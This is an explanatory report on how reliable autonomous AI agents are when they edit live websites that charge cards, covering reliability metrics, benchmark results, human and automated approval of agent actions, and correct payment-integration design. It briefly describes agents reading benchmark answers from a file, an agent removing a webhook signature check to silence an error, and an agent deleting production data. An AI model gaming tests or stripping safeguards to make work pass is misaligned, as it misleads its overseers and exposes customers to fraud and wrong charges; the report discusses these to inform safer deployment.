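# Reliability of Autonomous AI Agents on Live Websites That Take Payments

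## A live website and the agent that changes it

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a code editor or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Programmers first used agents to write software that a person would later check and install. Some operators now let agents change websites already open to customers, including sites that charge cards. Reliability on such a site differs from skill at writing code because the site keeps running while the agent works, customers act on what the pages show, and a completed charge stands unless someone reverses it.

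The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its research on agents in use. Anthropic adds that within a year the most sophisticated agents went from a single thread of conversation to groups of agents that work for hours on their own. In this report, *production* means the live system that real customers use, and an agent works *unsupervised* when no person approves each change before it takes effect.

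The rest of this report uses an invented site as its example. The site has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, so it takes in $20,000 a month, and about 50 people a day go through a new checkout. Subscribers type in requests, and the site calls another company's AI model for each one. An agent makes 20 changes a day to the site, or about 600 a month.

### The parts of the site and the path of a purchase

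| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pages | Show the customer the price, the subscribe button and the box for requests |
| Server code | Answers the browser, checks who has paid, exchanges messages with outside services |
| Database | Stores accounts, subscriptions and past requests |
| Payment processor | The company that charges cards and pays the merchant, such as Stripe or Alipay |
| AI integration | A feature of the site that calls an outside AI model, usually for a fee per use |
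| Hosting account | Rents out the computers that run the server code and database, and holds their settings and passwords |

A purchase involves most of these parts within seconds. Stripe's *Fulfill orders* describes the sequence. The customer clicks the subscribe button, and the site's server asks the processor to open a checkout session, a record of what the customer is buying, the price, and where the browser should go afterwards. The browser moves to the processor's payment page, the customer types in a card number, and the processor charges the card. The processor then sends the site's server a *webhook*, a message that reports an event, in this case a completed payment. The operator has already registered an address for these messages and, according to Stripe's instructions for that step, chosen which types of event to receive there.

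When the server receives the webhook, it checks the signature to verify that the message came from the processor. It looks up the session, confirms the payment, switches on the subscription in the database and records that it has done so. Stripe's payment page waits up to ten seconds for the server's reply before sending the customer to the site's thank-you page.

Stripe requires the webhook because a customer can pay and then lose the connection before the thank-you page loads. A site that switched on subscriptions only from that page would miss those customers but still pass a casual test. Stripe recommends the page as a second trigger because webhooks sometimes arrive late. With two triggers, the same payment can set off delivery twice, possibly at the same moment, so the delivery code has to be *idempotent*, meaning that it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times.

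The same property matters for requests from the site to the processor. If the connection drops during a charge, the site has no record of whether the charge went through. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* recommends making retries harmless. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how the site can do this by attaching a key to the request. If the site repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the stored first result without making a second charge.

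After the first payment, the processor charges the card automatically every month. Each subscriber pays a flat $10, but the AI company bills the site based on how much it uses the AI integration. Stripe sells metering that passes such costs on to customers per request or per token (the fragment of text by which AI companies measure use). The example site has no metering, so heavier use reduces its margin.

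### What the agent can reach

An agent can do to the site only what its tools and credentials allow. A credential is a password or key that a service accepts as proof of permission. For payments, Stripe gives agents a command-line program, written instructions on good practice, and a server through which they can read and write the resources in an account, such as customers and refunds. Stripe Projects, another Stripe product, lets an agent set up hosting, databases, login systems and monitoring from the command line. Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* gives the number of connected providers as 49. One agent can therefore have the access it needs to change everything listed in the table above.

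The damage an agent can do by mistake depends on the credential it holds. Stripe's *API keys* describes the main kinds (an API is the set of requests that one program can send to another). A publishable key can be publicly visible in a page's code because it cannot create charges or read account data. A secret key gives unrestricted permission over the whole account. A restricted key gives only the permissions that the operator selects, and Stripe recommends it for nearly every purpose. This advice follows *least privilege*, the practice of giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that rewrites help pages needs no payment key.

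Processors also issue separate keys for *test mode*, a practice environment where no real money moves, and *live mode*, where charges are real. Stripe now mostly calls its practice environments sandboxes, and Stripe's *Sandboxes* notes that a coding agent can create one, with working keys, without registering an account. Records in a sandbox do not exist in live mode, so an agent that holds only test keys cannot charge a real card, even by mistake. But the site's server needs a live key to take real payments, and an agent with full access to the hosting account may be able to read it.

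### From an edit to production

On a carefully run site, a change goes through several steps before it reaches customers. The agent edits a copy of the code and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the main version. Automated tests run, and the new version goes onto *staging*, a copy of the live system for trying out changes, where payments run in test mode. If it works there, the operator or the agent merges it, and the hosting service installs it in production.

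In *Advancing developer craft*, a Stripe keynote, Bu and Rajpurkar showed how short this path can be. Rajpurkar asked a prototype tool to add a phone number, a name and a consent box to a checkout form. The tool found the checkout code in her repository and wrote a pull request. She then merged a pull request she had opened just before the talk, refreshed the site, and saw the new form. The demonstration showed no staging step.

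When a change goes wrong, the operator can attempt a *rollback*, which returns software or data to an earlier state. Code is usually easy to roll back because the old version is still on file. Data is harder because restoring last night's copy of the database removes the damage but also every signup since. Neither kind of rollback changes the payment processor's records, so a wrong charge stands until someone refunds it.

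An agent with the right credential can directly change a price in the processor's account, a record in the production database or a setting in the hosting account, without a pull request or staging. Separate credentials for each environment partly prevent this. In Stripe Projects, according to Banna, agents start in the development environment and cannot touch production from there. But the product also lets operators share resources between environments, and a shared database would undo much of the separation.

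### Who approves a change

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every change before it takes effect. In a looser one, the agent makes changes live and a person reviews them afterwards, perhaps each evening. In a third, nobody reviews the changes, and an alarm or a customer's complaint reveals any problems. The last two both count as unsupervised work, because changes reach customers before anyone reviews them.

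Bu and Rajpurkar say that Stripe's internal coding agents ship more than 1,000 pull requests to production a week, and that a person reviews and approves each one. A company with a large engineering staff has enough people to do that. On the example site, reviewing 20 changes a day at ten minutes each would take someone more than three hours. Reviewing them in the evening would take less time, but a fault that goes live in the morning could affect most of the day's 50 checkouts before anyone looks.

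Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it may appear. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, but the artificial setting does not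 easily explain the decline within the session. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for replacing the requests with an automated check. People seem to do better when they review larger units of work, as users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

The automated check is now the default on most of Anthropic's plans. A classifier sorts each action as safe or risky, then allows or blocks it. An agent under such a check is unsupervised in the sense used here, however good the classifier is, because no person approves its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a related shift in ordinary software work, where a person hands over a bounded task and relies on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots.

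An operator can also let an agent take some types of action alone and require approval for others. Stripe lets an operator tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent. By default, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an agent using such a key needs a reviewer's approval to create refunds, cancel subscriptions, pay money out or convert currency. The operator can set an amount below which no approval is needed. In the keynote, with the limit at $100, an agent's $50 refund went through, and its $250 refund was held until Rajpurkar approved it. A sole owner can also use two-party approvals, because Stripe treats the agent and the account's administrator as separate parties.

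The default rules have two gaps that matter for the example site. They cover money leaving the account but not new charges to customers, although an operator can add a rule for those. They also apply only to requests made with the agent's own key. If the agent edits the server code so that it charges the wrong price, the server sends that request with its own key, and the default rules do not stop it.

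### How much of this work agents already do

Stripe's figures from 2026 show that agents work on payment code. Banna reports that agents account for nearly 40% of the traffic to Stripe's documentation and 70% of the requests for API resources made through its command-line program. Bu and Rajpurkar report that the documentation share was below 5% before it rose in 2025. Outside payments, Anthropic finds that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

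These figures measure how much agents are used, not whether they work unsupervised or succeed. An agent that reads a documentation page may have a programmer watching every step, and a command-line request may go to a sandbox. Banna calls agents "fully capable" of integrating with services like Stripe's on their own, but *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) found that agents averaged 78.1% on such integrations and only 29.4% when every necessary criterion had to pass. Banna also grants that setting up accounts, handling credentials and connecting services are often still too hard for agents alone.

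The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes Kubrio, a real business with a staff about as small as the example site's. Kubrio is a platform where children make films and games, and its founder, the only employee, runs it with agents. Each morning, his agent reviews balances, new and cancelled subscriptions, failed payments and refunds, and sends him a report. He plans to let it pay contractors too, but a person will still have to approve every payment.

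### What can go wrong

Wrong charges are the most direct harm. If renewals on the example site fall evenly through the month, about 67 cards are charged each day, and a pricing error that goes unnoticed for three days affects about 200 subscribers. A customer can also pay and get nothing if the webhook code fails after the processor takes the money, even though every page looks normal.

An agent that can edit the database can usually delete data from it too, and the deletion at the company PocketOS is a documented case of data loss. The example site loses about two checkouts for each hour of downtime, which also frustrates subscribers. A small edit can expose personal data. If new code drops the check on who is logged in, one subscriber may see another's requests, and a rollback can't undo that disclosure.

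Runaway bills come mostly from the AI integration. A fault that calls the model twice for each request doubles the cost without adding revenue, and one that retries endlessly can run up charges without limit unless the operator has set a cap. Stripe Projects has per-provider spending caps to limit such bills.

Broken promises to customers are harder to spot because the software may be working correctly. The agent can rewrite a pricing page to offer a free month, or tell a customer that a refund is on its way, and the owner learns of the promise only when a customer tries to claim it.

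## Reliability, and why a capable agent can lack it

An agent that usually does good work can still cause every one of these harms. Developers mostly advertise an agent's average success, the share of test tasks it completes when it tries each one once. The owner of the example site cannot use that number to work out whether an agent that added a discount code correctly today would do so again next week, or whether its typical failure is a misplaced button or a double charge.

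*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawn from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* means getting the same result from the same task under the same conditions. *Robustness* means continuing to perform well when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when a service times out or the owner types "bump new signups to 12" instead of last month's "raise the monthly price to $12 for new subscribers". *Predictability* means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so the owner knows which changes to check. *Safety*, which the paper defines narrowly, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much damage results.

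Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to AI agents, because nobody can list the tasks a general agent will face, and people disagree about what counts as a failure. The definition is easier to apply to a single website, whose owner can count the changes, decide what a fault is and ask how likely a month without one is.

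### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

Suppose two agents each try the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed on 90% of their attempts. The steady agent always completes nine of the tasks and never completes the tenth. The erratic agent can complete any of the ten, but fails each one at random 10% of the time.

Outcome consistency tells them apart. The tester runs each of T tasks several times, notes the share p of runs that succeed on each task, and computes

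outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where the sum runs over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent scores 1 on all ten tasks, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on each, so its outcome consistency is 0.64.

The steady agent is much easier to use. If it cannot move a subscriber from monthly to annual billing, the owner learns this, does that job herself and leaves the rest to the agent. She cannot divide the work this way with the erratic agent, because it might fail on any task.

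The formula gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time, so a consistency score means little without the success rate. It also overstates consistency when the tester makes only a few runs. Over five runs, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because many of its tasks would succeed all five times by luck.

Outcome consistency scores from the first version of the paper cannot be compared with current ones. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the authors' online dashboard, explains that the original formula divided a variance estimate corrected for small samples by an uncorrected maximum. Whenever the runs of a task disagreed, the ratio exceeded 1 and the score fell to zero. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored zero on that task, the same as one that succeeded three times in five. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser,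 Kapoor and Narayanan about that first version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Because of the error, those percentages are the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

### Confidence, broken rules and damage

To measure predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. The tester then sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin with what happened:

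calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

n is the number of tasks in a bin, and N is the total number of tasks. If an agent reports 90% confidence in every change and only 55% of the changes work, its calibration error is 0.35. The published calibration score is 1 minus this error.

Good calibration alone does not help an owner decide what to check. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell which changes failed. Discrimination measures this separately, as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so poor calibration and poor discrimination both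 lower it.

Safety has two components:

compliance = tasks with no broken rule / all tasks

harm score = 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation

A violation's severity is 0.25 if it is low-grade, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The harm score is 1 minus the expected severity of a violation, so a higher score means milder violations. Safety is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score), where the two factors are the chance of a violation and its expected severity.

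The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. If one of the month's 600 changes on the example site charged all 2,000 subscribers twice, compliance would be 599/600 and the harm score would be 0, but the safety score would still be 0.998 for a month with $20,000 in wrong charges. The paper therefore treats safety as a separate constraint that an agent must meet, so that good consistency cannot make up for poor safety.

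### Repeated attempts and a month of changes

Two measures describe what happens over several attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

The erratic agent's pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, while its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. The steady agent scores 90% on both measures, however many attempts it makes. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about pass@k, but every change on a live site takes effect, so pass^k is more relevant to the site's owner.

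The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a 2024 test in which an agent plays a customer-service worker. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability* reports that the best models of that time completed fewer than half of the retail tasks on a single run, and fewer than a quarter on all eight runs. Models have improved a lot since then, but their scores still fall when every repeated run must succeed. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine office tasks, and the best, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks on all five runs. Toloka sells services to AI developers and ran the study itself, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

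Even so, its results indicate that much of the failure comes from particular tasks that the models rarely or never complete. If every task were equally hard, 52% on five straight runs would imply about 88% on a single run, yet no model exceeds 70% on any of Toloka's scorings. In this respect, the best models are more like the steady agent than the erratic one.

The example site's agent makes 600 different changes a month. As with repeated attempts at the same task, the chance of a month without a fault is the success rate per change raised to the power of 600.

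| Success per change | Expected faulty changes a month | Chance of a month with none |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.24% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 99.999% | 0.006 | 99.4% |

A 99% success rate would be excellent on almost any test of agents, but the owner would still have a fault every five days on average. Many of those faults will be trivial, and the table doesn't account for how quickly someone notices them. A month without any fault is a strict standard, but the expected number of faults also matters under looser ones.

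The last column assumes independence, meaning that a fault in one change does not alter the chance of a fault in another. Real faults often share a cause. For example, the agent may misread how the site stores prices and repeat the mistake in every change it makes that afternoon. Suppose the 600 changes come in 60 batches of ten, and each batch has a 1% chance of failing as a whole. The expected number of faults is still six a month, but the chance of a clean month rises from 0.24% to 55%. Months with any faults now average about 13, up from about six. An owner who sees two clean months would therefore learn much less from them than the independent calculation suggests.

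Faults can also build on each other. If the agent gives a database field the wrong label, later changes that rely on the label may fail even though each was reasonable given what the agent found. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over long periods of work as an open research question, since most existing tests last minutes. They also point out that calculations in which a majority vote removes errors assume that the voters err independently, but models often share training data and may fail on the same things. A second agent that reviews the first one's work therefore removes fewer faults than multiplying their error rates would predict.

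### What fifteen models did

Rabanser and colleagues measured all of this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two tests, GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. In the airline tasks, a simulated customer asks for a booking, a change or a refund, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

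The protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off where the provider allows it. The team also had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In another condition, they renamed fields and changed date formats in the data the agent received. In a third, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or server error. GPT-4o then read the record of each run and marked any rules the agent had broken.

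Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability rose much less. The team found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's airline tasks allow fewer ways to go wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributed to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

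Individual results are uneven. The table combines scores from five Princeton sources: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Provider* (Gemini scores only) and *Benchmark* (GAIA scores only).

| Model and test | Average success | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
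| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The two newest models have opposite weaknesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash gives fairly repeatable results, but its confidence is hardly any higher when it succeeds than when it fails, so an owner could not use it to choose which changes to review. GPT-5.5 gives more useful warnings but is far less repeatable on GAIA. Its resource use on GAIA also varies between runs, with a typical spread of about half the average, so its running costs are hard to forecast.

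The τ-bench percentages that Princeton publishes are consistent with three runs of each task, not the five in the paper's protocol. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. If so, GPT-5.5 got the same result all three times on 21 of the 26 tasks and mixed results on the other five. It succeeded every time (pass^3) on 18 or 19 tasks and at least once (pass@3) on 23 or 24. The difference is the five tasks with mixed results, about a fifth of the total.

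Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 5 of its 78 conversations, and its harm score of 0.40 is possible only if GPT-4o rated at least one of the five as high in severity. At the same rate, an agent that handled 600 such conversations would break a rule in about 38 of them. The rate does not carry over directly to the example site, because these conversations were about airline bookings rather than website edits, but the kind of error does, because an agent that writes refund code must do similar arithmetic correctly.

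Most models scored close to 1 on robustness when tools failed or data changed format, and rewording the instructions did more harm, particularly on GAIA. But the test of tool failures was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to handle.

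That pseudocode also omits the case where an action goes through but the reply is lost, which idempotency keys guard against on payment sites. High fault robustness in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent would handle payment faults reliably.

The experiment also introduces one disturbance at a time, whereas several can occur together on a real site. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, reworded requests and tool failures in a single score and judges the agent by the final state of the system. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but its design is closer to real conditions, where the hosting service can falter while the owner is typing hurried requests.

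Princeton researchers found that agents could find the answers to GAIA's test questions in a file in their working directory or in copies posted online, and they blocked both routes for the final version. The newest models on their dashboard date from April and May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter because models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours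 or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the same month, estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

Even the 80% horizon is a low standard for a site owner. An agent that made 20 changes a day and succeeded on 80% of them would leave four faults a day. Most edits to a small site would take a skilled person much less than 16 hours, and a model with a horizon that long presumably succeeds on them far more than half the time. But the horizon can't be used to tell whether its success rate on those edits is 97% or 99.9%, and on the example site that is the difference between 18 faults a month and fewer than one. Time horizons also don't measure whether a model would succeed at the same task twice, whether it can detect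 its own failures, or how much harm those failures would do.

### Whether capability will make reliability redundant

One might object that, with progress this fast, nobody needs to measure reliability separately. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can accurately report full confidence every time. More capable models would then become reliable without anyone working on reliability directly.

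Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but reject it for any other. They write that current models still fail often on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. As long as failures remain, two agents with the same success rate can differ as much as the steady agent and the erratic one, and only the steady agent's failures are easy to find and contain.

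In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that unsupervised, high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They reject a linear extrapolation of their own results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That expectation is reasonable, but they present it as a judgment rather than a finding.

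The data support the objection more than the paper's headline suggests. On τ-bench, compliance rose from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to at least 0.94 for the three recent models in the table, although outsiders can't tell how much of this came from general capability and how much from training to follow rules. Calibration also improved sharply. The slow progress in consistency is partly due to the formula, which gives the same score to a task the model completes 20% of the time and one it completes 80% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 on outcome consistency largely because it failed the same tasks every time. A model that goes from failing regularly to succeeding regularly becomes far more useful, but its outcome consistency may hardly change.

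The recent models fit the objection less well. GPT-5.5's average success rate on the airline tasks was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, yet it broke rules in five conversations, compared with four for GPT-5.2. That difference is noise, but compliance did not visibly improve. The test is also too small to show whether an agent reaches the success rates that the example site needs. An agent with no violations in 78 conversations could still have a true violation rate of nearly 4%.

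Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable where nobody does. They suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the test environment.

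## What a correct payment integration requires

A minimum score for payment work is only as good as the list of requirements it is based on. A payment integration, the code that connects a site to its payment processor, has many requirements that aren't visible on the checkout page. Most of the requirements deal with customers who cheat, messages that get lost or repeated, and events that happen weeks after the sale.

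### From the price to the delivery

The site's server has to set the price. Code on a page runs on the customer's machine, and the customer can change whatever it sends. If the subscribe button sends a plan and a price, and the server forwards both to the payment processor, someone can edit the price to $1 and subscribe at that price. The button should send only the name of the plan, and the server should look up the price.

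Secret keys have to stay on the server because anyone can read code that reaches the browser. According to Stripe's *Protecting against compromised API keys*, a stranger with a secret key could pose as the site, commit fraud, trigger payouts and change the account's settings. An agent could expose the key with one misplaced line, for instance by calling the processor directly from the page because that is the shortest way to make a button work. Visitors may copy the key before the line is deleted, so the owner also has to replace the key.

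The server also has to verify the signature on each webhook. The address that receives webhooks is public, so anyone who finds it can send a fake payment notice. Stripe warns that without verification, an attacker could use such messages to obtain goods or access to accounts. Stripe computes the signature from the time, the exact text of the message and a secret it shares with the site. The server repeats the calculation and checks that the results match, and a forger can't produce a match without the secret. Including the time lets the server reject a genuine message that someone has recorded and sent again later. By default, Stripe's libraries reject messages more than five minutes old.

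Genuine messages fail this check if other software on the server reformats the text first. An agent could make the error disappear by removing the check, and real payments would then go through normally.

A failed signature check also has to stop the code. One Ruby example in Stripe's webhook documentation, as it stood in October 2026, loads the message before verifying it. If the signature is wrong, the code prints a warning and sets an error status but still runs the lines that handle the payment. The page's dedicated example of signature checking rejects the message immediately. An agent that copied the faulty example would build a site that appears to verify signatures but acts on forged messages.

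A genuine message proves that a payment happened, but the server still has to check that the amount and currency match the order. Suppose the example site added an annual plan at $100. Code that switched on the annual plan after any successful payment would give it to people who had paid $10. Code that compared only the number could accept 10 yen, worth less than ten US cents, instead of $10.

The server has to wait for confirmation it can trust before it delivers a purchase. A visit to the thank-you page does not confirm payment, because a customer can type the page's address without paying. The processor's message that a checkout is complete does not always mean that the money has arrived, because some bank payments take days, and Stripe reports their success or failure in a later message. The server therefore has to read the payment's status before it delivers. Otherwise, a customer with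 an empty bank account gets a subscription. Stripe's *Reading the signals*, by David Benchi, who reviews payment integrations for large businesses, describes the opposite mistake, in which sites ignored the later message and refunded slow payments that had succeeded.

### One payment, two messages

Processors generally promise to deliver each message at least once, not exactly once. If the site's reply gets lost, the processor cannot tell whether the message arrived, so it sends another copy. Stripe keeps trying for up to three days. A slow reply can have the same effect, according to Square's *Mutiple webhooks called payments.updated*. In *Stripe sent the same purchase webhook 4 times*, Kurian describes a single purchase that produced four copies of the message, all correctly signed. A site that didn't check for duplicates would have emailed the buyer four licences and recorded four sales.

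Switching on a subscription twice does no harm, because it is still on. Adding something twice does. Suppose the example site also sells packs of 100 extra requests, and its code handles each payment message like this:

```
when a payment message arrives:
    verify the signature and the amount
    add 100 requests to the customer's balance
    reply "received"
```

If the message arrives twice, the customer gets 200 requests for the price of 100. Each message carries an event number that stays the same in every copy, so the obvious repair is to look the number up first:

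```
when a payment message arrives:
    verify the signature and the amount
    if the event number is in the list of handled events:
        reply "received" and stop
    add 100 requests to the customer's balance
    save the event number in the list
    reply "received"
```

This works when the second copy comes a minute later. It fails when both copies arrive together, because the server can handle them at the same time:

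| Step | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the number and finds nothing | |
| 2 | | Looks up the number and finds nothing |
| 3 | Adds 100 requests | |
| 4 | | Adds 100 requests |
| 5 | Saves the number | Saves the number |

The solution uses two features of ordinary databases. A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. A uniqueness rule makes the database reject a second entry with the same number.

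```
when a payment message arrives:
    verify the signature and the amount
    begin transaction
        insert the event number, which must be unique
        if the database refuses it as a duplicate:
            cancel the transaction, reply "received" and stop
        add 100 requests to the customer's balance
    commit transaction
    reply "received"
```

Now the second copy's insertion waits until the first transaction finishes, then fails because the number is already there. If the server crashes before the commit, the database discards both the number and the credit, so the handler treats the processor's next copy as new. If the handler instead saved the number in a separate transaction before adding the credit, a crash between the two steps would cause it to ignore every later copy, and the customer would never receive the credit they paid for.

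*Stripe Webhooks in Production*, a developer's guide, implements this design in database code and points out that Stripe sometimes sends two events with different IDs about the same change, which the design doesn't catch. The thank-you page, Stripe's recommended second trigger, creates another gap because it has no event ID. For a purchase, the site can close both gaps by requiring the checkout session ID to be unique in its records instead, since every route to delivery shares that ID.

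Rolling back a database transaction does not undo an email or a request already sent to another company. The site should instead record the email to be sent in the same transaction and have a separate program send it. Stripe expects a quick reply to each webhook event, so the server should leave slow work until after it replies. But it should save the event first, because if it replies and then crashes before saving, Stripe will not resend the event.

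### A charge sent twice

Duplicates also arise in the other direction, when the site repeats an unanswered charge request without an idempotency key and the customer pays twice.

Stripe's subscription product runs renewals itself, so the example site risks charging subscribers twice for a renewal only if it has its own billing program, which an agent might write to support an unusual pricing rule. Suppose that program charges all 2,000 subscribers, the server restarts before recording the results, and the program starts over without idempotency keys. The overcharge is 2,000 × $10 = $20,000, a month's revenue, not counting any fees or disputes.

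An idempotency key prevents a repeated run from charging customers twice only if both runs use the same key. A program that generates a random key each time it starts would still charge everyone twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises saving the key so that it survives a restart, or deriving it from something fixed, such as a shopping cart's ID. For renewals, the key could combine the subscriber's ID and the billing month.

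Stripe may delete an idempotency key after 24 hours, and repeating the payment request after that can create a new charge. A billing program restarted two days later therefore needs the site's own record of who has paid for which month.

A charge may have succeeded even when the processor returns a code 500, which reports a fault on its side. In the older version of Stripe's interface, repeating the request with the same key returns the same stored error, and an agent that uses a new key to get past the error can start a second charge. Stripe advises developers to check the outcome of the original request before trying again. The newer version, according to Stripe, tries to complete the failed work when the request is repeated, so correct code depends on the version in use.

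### Renewals, cancellations and refunds

A subscription site has to update each customer's access as later payments succeed or fail. If the code handles only the first payment, people whose cards stop working keep their access indefinitely. If 3% of the example site's renewals permanently failed each month, the number of people using the site without paying would grow by about 60 a month, and the owner would still pay the AI company for their requests.

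Stripe's *Using webhooks with subscriptions* tells developers to grant access when a message reports a paid invoice and the subscription is active. Stripe sends another message when a payment fails, and how to respond is partly a business decision. Paddle, another payment company, recommends keeping access for overdue subscribers while asking them to update their card. Piano, which sells subscription software, gives customers a grace period if Stripe has scheduled another payment attempt and ends their access if it hasn't. A handler that checks only for cancelled subscriptions may miss unpaid ones, because Stripe can leave these marked as overdue or unpaid, depending on the account's settings.

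A customer who cancels halfway through the month has usually paid for the whole month, so the code should record when the paid period ends and remove access then. It also has to cancel the subscription with the payment processor. If it updates only the site's database, the account page will show the subscription as cancelled while the processor keeps charging the card.

The integration also needs a rule for when a refund ends access. A full refund of the current month would normally end it, but a $2 refund for a day's outage would not. The code should prevent refunds from exceeding what the customer paid, and a double click should not produce two refunds. Whether to grant a refund is a separate judgement.

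Messages about these events can arrive out of order. If a message that a subscription is active arrives after one saying it was cancelled, a simple handler restores access. Paddle tells developers to compare each event's time with the last one they stored. Stripe tells them not to, because its standard events record time only to the second and two events can share a timestamp. It suggests fetching missing records from Stripe instead. An agent that applies one processor's method to the other can therefore write a handler that appears to account for event order but does so incorrectly.

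### Why a working checkout page hides these faults

An owner who tests the site by buying a subscription checks only one path, in which an honest customer pays with a valid card. Each fault above appears only under conditions that this test leaves out, such as a forged request, a duplicate message or a failed renewal a month later.

Faults in the payment code often produce no error message either. Stripe's article describes a site that created the order from the customer's browser after the bank had approved the payment. If the customer closed the tab at that moment, the bank held the money, but no order existed and the error log was empty. On another site, only 43% of payment attempts appeared to succeed, while the true rate was above 90%. The code kept resubmitting cards that could never work, and every attempt counted as another failure. An owner who saw the 43% figure would probably have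 blamed the processor.

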